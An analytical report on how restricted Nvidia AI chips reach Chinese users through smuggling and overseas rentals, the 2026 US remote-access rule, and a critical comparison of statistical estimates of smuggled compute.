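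TechCentral's *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) describes a review of tender documents that showed Chinese military bodies themselves buying small batches of banned chips. The New York Times found that more than a dozen state organisations, some with military ties, were buying banned chips, and linked the chips to research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters.

It seems well established that some restricted chips have reached Chinese military researchers, but there is much less evidence that the military receives a large share of smuggled chips or that any particular weapon depends on them. Small purchases could still matter, because a few dozen chips are enough for many research projects. The most sensitive buyers probably don't appear in public tenders.

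### Running chips without Nvidia's support

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are a bad investment because it services and supports only authorised products. "Trying to cobble together data centres from smuggled products is a losing proposition," it told the Financial Times. The owner of a smuggled server has no warranty, so it must pay to repair or replace a failed chip. It also cannot call Nvidia's engineers when a large installation performs badly.

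Networking can also be a problem. Training a large model requires fast links between servers as well as fast chips, and a buyer who collects servers from several traders may not get matching equipment. Some networking hardware that the United States controls still reaches China, such as the restricted Nvidia switch in the Peking University order. Ready-built systems such as the GB300 rack, which connects its own 72 chips, solve part of the problem.

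Independent repairers provide some of the support that Nvidia withholds. Gamers Nexus met technicians who move processors from dead circuit boards to working ones, and who upgrade boards to have more memory than Nvidia's official products. Owners can also buy spare parts and sell machines they no longer need on the resale market. But repairing boards one at a time is slow, and it can't replace the help of a manufacturer that can diagnose faults across thousands of chips.

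Nvidia's staff may have seen at least one of these installations. A broker who calls himself William described a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection. Nvidia personnel reportedly visited to check that the equipment was properly installed. This seems to conflict with a policy of supporting only authorised products, though the staff may not have known how the buyer obtained the chips, and the account comes from a single broker.

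Nvidia's economic argument has become stronger as prices have risen. A mark-up of 50%, as in mid-2025, reduces computing power per dollar by a third, and a price five or six times the US level reduces it by at least 80%. But Chinese companies can't buy at the US price, so they compare a smuggled server with Chinese chips or with renting abroad, and some still choose the smuggled server.

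## Chinese companies' use of chips outside China

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in another country and use them remotely. The seller can export the chips lawfully, and everyone may know where they are, but there may be no record of who uses them or for what.

A rental usually involves several companies. A data centre operator provides the building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud company owns the servers. The tenant logs in from China, uploads its data and software, runs its jobs and downloads the results. The operator can see how much power the servers draw, and the cloud company knows who signed the contract. Neither necessarily knows what the tenant is computing or whether it is giving others access.

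### What the law allows

Until November 2026, the law depended mainly on who owned the chips. A Chinese company could generally rent as many as it liked if neither their owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, subject to the Entity List and rules against military and weapons uses. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned buyers abroad needed licences, but its guidance did not tell bona fide data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop.

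Since 19 November, the law has also depended on who uses the chips, and how many. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the hardware, although some summaries say that it treats remote access as an export. It requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre, or transfer them within a country, when the supplier knows that the site will exceed the 760-H100 threshold for Chinese tenants. A site that takes on such tenants later may need one too, because the rule also covers changes in how chips are used after export.

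| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent buys 5,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | Generally no licence | Licence needed, because of both the country and the tenant |
| A Japanese company does the same in Japan | Generally no licence | Licence needed because of the tenant |
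| The Japanese company buys only 500 H100s, and has no other Chinese tenants | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company therefore can't avoid the rule just by spreading one large installation over ten buildings.

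Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show to users, are exempt. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of the largest data center tenants in Southeast Asia. But the same chips can also train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its tenant is running.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS can still revise it and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Existing services that don't have a licence by the February deadline "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

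The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access in the export control statute, so the agency would no longer have to regulate it through shipments of hardware. The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among pending legislation. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers were also trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

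### The rental industry in Southeast Asia

Chinese and American technology companies have gone to Southeast Asia for land and electricity. Malaysia alone attracted RM123.5 billion (around $30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*).

*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times analysis of investment filings, trade records and industry data on 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The analysis found that companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. The customers included ByteDance and Alibaba. By the end of September, American investors, including Wall Street banks and managers of state pensions, had put almost $7.5 billion into China-linked companies that build, equip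 or operate the region's data centres.

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, measured capacity instead of counting sites. She estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in the same four countries is linked to China through known owners and tenants, and that the share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The tenants of about 31% of capacity are therefore unknown. If Chinese companies accounted for the same share of this capacity as of the rest, the total would be about 46%, but tenants who don't disclose their names may well differ from those who do.

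Both studies found that about a third of the industry has a visible link to China. Neither shows how many AI chips Chinese companies rent, because a data centre with a Chinese owner can have an American tenant, and a building of ordinary web servers counts towards capacity but contains no AI chips.

The new rule has already disrupted the business. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The effects may reach beyond the five countries that now need licences. Garcia Herrero says that deals in Japan are under review and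 that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could be affected.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Some of the chips in Southeast Asia came from Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or resold them, according to *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026). The article identified two Chinese-owned buyers in California, RiCloud AI and Aivres. RiCloud AI is a data centre company in San Jose and is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, and its chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university, according to *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the findings. Aivres is the server maker that took large orders from Megaspeed's subsidiary.

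AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California firms* (2026) notes that the US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

A sale from Nvidia to a company in San Jose is not an export, so it doesn't normally need an export licence, whoever owns the buyer. The export rules apply when the chips leave the country. A Chinese-owned company that sent them to its own data centre in Malaysia would have needed a licence even before November 2026, but one that sold them to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally would not. The public findings don't give enough detail to show which of these happened in each deal.

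Buying in California also removes a warning sign. A server maker that receives a large order from an unknown company in Kuala Lumpur may wonder where the servers will end up, but an order from an established Nvidia partner in San Jose looks like ordinary domestic business. Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud AI as domestic in its filings.

### Counting by location and by user

Suppose a Californian company with a Chinese parent buys 1,000 servers, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The servers could reasonably be counted as American based on the buyer's location, Malaysian based on their own location, or Chinese based on the location of either the parent company or the user.

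| Method | Country credited with the chips | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| By the buyer's headquarters | United States | Nvidia's accounts |
| By location | Malaysia | Customs and data centre records |
| By the owner's ultimate parent | China | Company registers |
| By user | China | The rental contract |

Counting chips by user gives a better idea of how large a model Chinese developers can train, while counting them by location shows which government could send inspectors or order the servers switched off.

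Combining counts by location with counts by user produces errors. If Malaysia had 100,000 chips, of which Chinese companies rented 40,000, and China had another 500,000, a count by user would assign 60,000 to Malaysia and 540,000 to China. An analyst who added Malaysia's 100,000 from customs data to China's 540,000 from a study of users would get 640,000 instead of 600,000, because this counts the rented chips twice.

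Chips are hard to count by user because a tenant may rent one for only a few weeks. If Chinese companies rent 10,000 chips for six months and an Indonesian bank rents them for the other six, the companies' use for the year is 5,000 chip-years. A count on a single day would give either 10,000 or zero, depending on the date. Customs records don't show the change of user, because the chips don't move.

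Rental sites can also become a source of smuggled hardware. A cloud company has ordinary reasons to order thousands of servers, store some in boxes and move others between buildings. If it sends 10,000 of its rented chips to the tenant's own data centre in China, the number of chips in China rises, but the number used by Chinese companies stays the same. An analyst who estimates rentals from Malaysian imports and then adds an estimate of smuggling will count those 10,000 chips twice. Grunewald quotes a report by The Information that Megaspeed, which rented servers to Alibaba, either rented chips out from Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. Without knowing how many went each way, an analyst can't divide Megaspeed's chips between the two estimates.

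### Renting compared with smuggling

For a Chinese company, renting chips abroad is in many ways better than buying smuggled servers. The chips' owner can get the support that Nvidia withholds from smuggled servers, and the company avoids paying the smuggling mark-up.

Distance is not much of an obstacle to Chinese companies using chips abroad. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in around 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than 15 minutes to send back to China. Ten petabytes of video would take about three months at the same speed, so the company would need a faster connection or would have to ship the drives. Chinese limits on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger problem than the network.

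Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training depends less on location than inference does, because delays matter when a trained model is answering users. But a signal in optical fibre takes only about 40 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Singapore and back, a delay most chatbot users would not notice.

The main disadvantage of renting chips is that a company can lose access to them when a US rule changes, as Chinese tenants may in February 2027. The US government has no comparable way to shut down a smuggled server in Shenzhen. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running them abroad. This makes some sense, because training a leading model requires one large installation, while a company can answer users' questions from many small ones. It would have to keep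 those sites separate, though, because the rule may otherwise treat them as linked.

Renting is also less private. Brookings warns that host governments may have legal powers to make data centre companies disclose data or change how they operate. The warning is about American data centres abroad, but a Chinese tenant in Malaysia faces the same risk. The most sensitive military users therefore have good reason to prefer chips in China, even at a much higher price.

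### The arguments for and against allowing rentals

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government chose, and for good reasons. Supporters of rentals say that renting out chips brings revenue to American companies instead of Huawei, gives Washington access it can take away, and keeps the chips where outsiders can see them.

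BIS's case for restricting chip rentals outside China is that a Chinese company can train the same model on a rented chip as on a smuggled one. It says these models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Rented chips may supply almost a quarter of China's computing power in 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by Garcia Herrero.

The $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business suggests that the revenue is real. The leverage is weaker than it looks, especially over training, because cutting off a tenant's access doesn't take back a finished model it has already downloaded. Using the leverage also risks retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and China dominates the supply of rare earths. Garcia Herrero also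 notes that the trade truce between the two countries ends on 10 January.

The argument from visibility is stronger, but it supports licensed rentals better than the unrestricted ones that existed before November. An inspector can visit a data centre in Johor far more easily than one in Shenzhen. Yet years of mostly lawful rentals produced no public record of tenants, which is why Garcia Herrero's upper estimate is almost twice her lower one. BIS could use its case-by-case review to approve some rentals on condition that operators report who their tenants are and how many chips those tenants use. If it refuses nearly every application, it will learn little about the tenants, and some of them will probably turn to smuggled chips.

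## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Investigators and reporters can describe only the smuggling they have noticed. Epoch AI published a statistical model in April 2026 to estimate the rest. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The model is a Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the share of smuggling that is detected, the analysts choose a range of plausible values. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times. The central estimate is the median, the figure that half of the simulated totals exceed. The interval depends as much on the analysts' judgment about each input as on the data.

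Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain outside China, and the resale estimate starts with the dealers who sell them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

### The diversion estimate

Epoch AI's database lists 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases, Super Micro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000 H100e), make up about nine tenths of that computing power. The other ten range from Aperia, with about 10,000 chips, to a college student who carried six. Only the Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal, and its 1,776 chips are about 1% of the chips in the database.

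Some of these chips may never have reached China. The model therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted Super Micro servers, and a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of diverted Megaspeed chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, based on a median accuracy of 80% and a range of 61% to 94%. It then scales up the result to account for unreported smuggling.

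A simple calculation using a middle value for each input illustrates how the simulation works but does not replace it.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: 141,000, less a quarter | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000, less half | 55,500 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,250 |
| Less a fifth for inaccurate reports | 153,000 |

If these 153,000 H100e are 80% of all the compute smuggled, the total is about 190,000 H100e. If they are 25%, it is about 610,000, and if they are 10%, it is about 1.5 million. The simulation's diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median differs from the illustration's middle figure of 610,000 because the simulation draws inputs from ranges, while the illustration uses one value for each input.

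Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. Its main text has 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's median is what a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long right tail) would give for that range, and the model uses a lognormal distribution for the number of dealers. The simulation may therefore have used the footnote's range, but this is only a guess. The discrepancy matters mainly at the low end of the totals. Using 60% instead of 80% raises the lowest total in the illustration from 190,000 to 255,000.

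The detection rate affects the estimate far more than any other input. The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the rest stay at their middle values.

| Input | Value giving a low total | Total, H100e | Value giving a high total | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 190,000 | 10% | 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | None | 430,000 | All 50,000 | 790,000 |
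| Super Micro servers that reached China | $1.25 billion | 500,000 | $2.5 billion | 720,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% | 470,000 | 94% | 720,000 |

The $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China would be only about 29,000 H100e at the same conversion rate.

### The resale estimate

The resale estimate borrows heavily from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells.

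CNAS based its estimate of the number of vendors on the roughly 70 online distributors that the Wall Street Journal found in 2024. Its own searches of Baidu, JD.com and Taobao found about as many. The study assumed that the true number could be half or double that, because some vendors might have nothing to sell or might run several shops, and others might not advertise at all. This gave a 90% range of 38 to 150 vendors, with a midpoint of about 75. For sales per vendor, the study used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year, with a geometric mean of about 1,600 a year.

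Seventy-five dealers each selling 1,600 chips a year would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI then adds the chips that companies smuggle for themselves. It assumes that dealers handle 82% of the trade, with a range of 57% to 96%, which raises the total to about 146,000 a year.

This still understates the simulated result, because the market total depends on average sales per vendor, and a few very large sellers raise that average. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the typical vendor sells 1,600 chips a year but the average is about 2,700. The total for 2024 is then close to 250,000 chips. For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them, and the same calculation gives about 210,000 chips. With the model's mix of chip types, the two years total nearly 590,000 H100e.

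The median of Epoch AI's resale estimate is higher, at about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Part of the difference probably comes from the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20. The model allows for much larger sellers in those months because one distributor, Gate of the Era, had reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips.

Sales per vendor are the weakest part of this estimate. CNAS combined the news reports and found that vendors sold an average of about 200 chips a year, which it used as the bottom of its range. It had reason to go higher, because journalists had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and the largest smugglers may avoid journalists. But 75 vendors selling 200 chips each would sell only 15,000 a year, so most of the resale total comes from an assumption about large sellers, whom few people have observed.

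CNAS also tried to estimate how many chips sellers had in stock, using 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The listings also can't show annual sales, since a dealer may sell its whole stock several times a year or not at all.

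### How the two estimates become one

The simulation averages a diversion total and a resale total in each run, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The median is 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The combined median is 660,000, which is above their midpoint, although the weighting might suggest a result somewhat below it.

The reason is that both sets of results have a long right tail. Suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 100,000, 200,000 or 600,000, so each has a median of 200,000. If they are independent, the median of their averages across the nine equally likely pairs is 350,000, because a single high value is enough to pull up the average. Averaging also makes extreme totals rarer, so the combined interval is narrower than either separate one.

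Such narrowing makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and so tend to offset each other, but here they are only partly unrelated. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both estimates rely on the same few newspaper investigations and on similar assumptions about the mix of chips. If Epoch AI had treated the two estimates as alternatives and drawn each total from one or the other, the interval would have been wider.

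Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, but "very likely" would fit the model better. The model's 90% interval starts at 290,000, which normally leaves a 5% chance of a lower figure, and the discounted evidence comes to only about 153,000.

### Why agreement with other estimates is weak evidence

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Its simulation includes small dealers and a second route, in which genuine cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. CNAS assumed that there were one to ten such companies, but put the chance that smugglers used this route alongside the dealers in 2024 at only 20%. It assigned a further 5% to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong.

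The cases that have since become public look more like the second route. Both Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case ordered in bulk, and together they dominate the diversion database. A model based mainly on small sellers could therefore miss a large scheme that delivers straight to its customers. The dealer count still has some use, because bulk buyers may supply dealers in China.

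The third estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It gives a total of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 193,500 to 1,345,000. It takes the 2024 figure from CNAS and adds 312,000 H100e for 2025 from a similar simulation. The estimate must date from about April 2026, not April 2025 as Epoch AI lists it, because it uses the Super Micro indictment.

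| Median and 90% interval | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
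| Both years, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS row for 2024 to H100e. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are weaker than an H100, so 136,000 chips equal only 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. With the conversion, its overall total would be about 415,000 H100e.

The three groups' intervals overlap a great deal, but their estimates are not independent. Epoch AI reuses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in 2024, while ChinaTalk reuses the CNAS result. Both also draw on the Financial Times report of $1 billion in sales and on the Super Micro indictment. Analysts from the other two groups commented on Epoch AI's work before publication, which is good practice but makes very different answers less likely. If the CNAS assumption about sales per vendor is several times too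 high, all three estimates for 2024 are too high, though Epoch AI's diversion route would limit the error in its estimate.

Different assumptions about chip types explain about half of the remaining gap. By Epoch AI's own figures, it counted 23% more chips over the two years than CNAS and ChinaTalk combined (466,000 against 378,000), but its total in H100e is 47% higher. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s in 2024 and an even split between Blackwell and older chips in 2025.

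People who repeat these estimates can easily confuse the number of chips with the amount of computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took "over 450,000 advanced AI chips" into China in 2024 and 2025. This wording is correct if the figure came from Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips. If it came from ChinaTalk's 452,000, it measures computing power, and the number of chips is smaller.

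Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, which look more precise than they are. For 2024, it divided its annual total among the quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, assigning 18% to the first quarter and 33% to the last. The rise during that year therefore comes from an assumption about supply rather than from observations of smuggling.

### Does the detection rate fit?

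Epoch AI based its median detection rate of 25% partly on research that puts the rate at about 25% for tax evasion and about 33% for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a fraudulent buyer can go through years of its invoices, while customs officers who seize a parcel of drugs learn only about that parcel. The Super Micro case supports this, since a single investigation exposed purchases worth $2.5 billion.

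A serious weakness of the comparison is that a detection rate can count either offenders or goods. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, two that move 100,000 chips each and eight that move 5,000 each, for a total of 240,000. If investigators find only the two large ones, they have found 20% of the schemes but 83% of the chips. An analyst who divided the 200,000 known chips by 20% would estimate a million, more than four times the true number.

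Chip smuggling may well resemble this example. A large scheme needs more warehouse space, more forged leases and more people who know about it, and its orders are hard to reconcile with the buyer's power supply. If large schemes are easier to find, the share of smuggled computing power that is detected is higher than the share of schemes detected, and the true total is lower than an estimate that uses the detection rate for fraud.

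The opposite risk is that one large scheme is still hidden, and its discovery could shift the estimate as the Super Micro case did. At a 25% detection rate, the calculation above gives 610,000 H100e with that case and about 270,000 without it. Unsealing the indictment did not change the number of chips in China. News of the case alone also raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

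Tax authorities can check their detection rates by auditing taxpayers at random. Nobody has audited buyers of AI servers this way, and the available search methods give very different results. C4ADS searched shipping records for named chips and found $13.4 million worth, well under 1% of what one indictment alleges. C4ADS reasonably argues that because some cases appear in open records, the problem must extend beyond them, but this doesn't show how much smuggling the records miss.

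The resale estimate provides a rough check on the assumed detection rate of 25%. If its median of 700,000 H100e is right, the discounted cases make up about 22% of the trade, which is close to that assumption. But the ends of the resale interval imply detection rates of 67% and 7%, so the check rules out few possible rates.

Detection rates should also rise as old cases are discovered. The EarthMade indictment of October 2026 concerns shipments in 2023 and 2024 and may cover more than 8,000 chips that were not in the April database. If these were all H100s, adding them and still dividing by a detection rate of 25% would raise the total by about 26,000 H100e. But the April model had already allowed for undiscovered cases of this kind, so an analyst who adds each new case without raising the detection rate will count some of the same smuggling twice.

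The same reasoning applies to the report that Alice Huang helped to arrange shipments of 240,000 chips. The report could be entirely true without making Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips too low. Although 240,000 is more chips than the whole database contains, the median leaves room for about 309,000 outside the database, before any discount for false allegations. If most of the shipments took place in 2024 and 2025 and were separate from the other cases, the report would mainly suggest that the very low totals are wrong.

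### How much of the Megaspeed entry should remain?

Epoch AI entered Megaspeed and the Super Micro buyer separately in April, before the Department of Justice linked the two cases, so some servers might appear in both entries. According to Oreskovic, the December indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

If no server is counted in both the Megaspeed and Super Micro figures, the database total stays at 282,000 H100e. It would fall to 171,000 H100e if all 50,000 Megaspeed chips were already among the 80,000 attributed to Super Micro. In the illustration, this would lower the total at a 25% detection rate from 610,000 to about 430,000.

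The actual overlap is probably much closer to zero. The Megaspeed figure comes from its imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, which would not normally include servers that the Super Micro buyer, reportedly a Thai company, allegedly sent on to China. Super Micro also put a hold on Megaspeed in early 2025, which should have kept direct sales to Megaspeed small after that.

Inquisitr describes an alleged Japanese order and a request for another 256 servers. If both went ahead and each server held eight B200s, they would total about 10,000 chips, or 25,000 H100e. That is a more realistic size for the overlap than 111,000, though the overlap could be larger because the indictment also alleges other purchases for Megaspeed. But the Japanese order seems to fall outside the $2.5 billion, so if Super Micro filled it and the servers reached China, the database is missing them.

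Nvidia's later count could matter more. If Nvidia found substantially all of the 50,000 chips in Southeast Asia, the Megaspeed entry should be close to zero, and the illustrated total would again fall to about 430,000 at 25% detection. A complete overlap would remove the same entry, so the two corrections can't both apply in full. Epoch AI's combined estimate would fall by a smaller proportion because the resale estimate doesn't use the Megaspeed audit.

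Nvidia's count is unpublished and did not include a physical check of every chip, so it justifies discounting the Megaspeed entry by more than the 50% in the April model, but not removing it. Assuming a 25% chance that all of the chips went to China and a 75% chance that none did, the expected Megaspeed figure would be about 28,000 H100e and the illustrated total about 520,000.

### Trade data and estimates for 2026

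Customs statistics offer a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on indictments or interviews with dealers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A Malaysian exporter has good reason to declare another destination, whereas Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods from their own customs service.

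At the conversion rate Epoch AI used for Super Micro, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. That is plausible for one of several countries on the smuggling routes. The conversion is rough because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and Chinese buyers may have declared prices that include the smugglers' mark-up.

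Such gaps also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a shipment to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. A Malaysian-made server that passed through Hong Kong could produce the same mismatch, whether or not it contained an AI chip.

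Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, try to separate AI servers from ordinary ones by price. Servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. The average rose sharply in 2026. The analysts estimate from public trade statistics that this trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. Many of the shipments, but apparently not all, were direct imports into China.

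At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. If all were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100e, they would add about 550,000 H100e in less than a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for all of 2025. The real figure could be lower if the $11 billion includes ordinary servers or equipment that stayed in Southeast Asia. The analysts call their public sources "infallible", but even if the customs entries are accurate, the number of smuggled chips is inferred from an average price.

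SemiAnalysis also reports, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. This appears to be a running total, not a figure for 2026 alone. An eight-chip H100 server needs about 13 kilowatts, including cooling and electrical losses, and an eight-chip B200 server needs about 18. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 920,000 H100e if every chip were an H100 and 1.65 million if every chip were a B200. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 leaves roughly 260,000 to a million H100e for 2026, a range that includes the 550,000 implied by the trade data.

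These figures suggest that smuggling continued on at least the scale of 2025, but both come from the same firm, which sells the underlying data and keeps some of its sources private. In April, Epoch AI was less certain whether smuggling would grow or shrink. It noted that tighter controls had encouraged smuggling in 2025, that the rules had since loosened on paper, and that the exposure of several large operations might reduce it. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, many of which would not appear in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures.

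## What the uncertain count does to assessments of China's AI capability

China's total computing power is less uncertain than the amount smuggled, because smuggled chips are only part of it. The table adds the low, central and high estimates of smuggling to Epoch AI's figure of about 1.2 million H100e for lawful imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. The last column assumes a world total of 22 million H100e, because Epoch AI says 660,000 H100e was roughly 3% of the world's stock.

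| Smuggled, H100e | Total in China, H100e | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 13% |

The high estimate of smuggling is 5.5 times the low one, but it makes China's total computing power only 1.9 times as large. The world total is the same under both estimates because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips. The rest of the world had about 14 times China's computing power under the low estimate and 7 times under the high one.

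The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain, partly because outsiders have to estimate how many chips Chinese factories make. If the true number were a quarter higher, the smuggled shares would be 16%, 31% and 52%. If it were a quarter lower, they would be 24%, 42% and 64%.

Whichever figures are right, China had far less computing power than the rest of the world. How much it gained from smuggling is much less clear. Smuggled chips may have added a quarter to the computing power it had from other sources, or more than doubled it.

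### What China's computing power consists of

The totals above are a year old and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. The remaining 3.6 million is nearly twice Epoch AI's central total for the end of 2025. Much of the increase is probably real, though some of it may arise because the two groups count Chinese chips differently.

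Grunewald estimated in November that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. If that compute totals 4.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), "almost half" means 45% to 49%, and 1 million H100e is rented, then 1.1 to 1.25 million H100e is smuggled. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China, which implies 920,000 to 1.65 million H100e.

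| Part of China's compute, 2026 | H100e | Share of 4.6 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | About 1 million | 22% | Institute for Progress |
| Smuggled | 1.1–1.25 million | 23–27% | Calculated from Grunewald's "almost half" |
| H200s delivered under licence | About 40,000 | Under 1% | Grunewald |
| Chinese chips and earlier lawful imports | 2.3–2.5 million | 50–54% | Remainder |

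The remainder includes H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. It is calculated by subtracting the other parts from the total, so any errors in those parts also affect the remainder.

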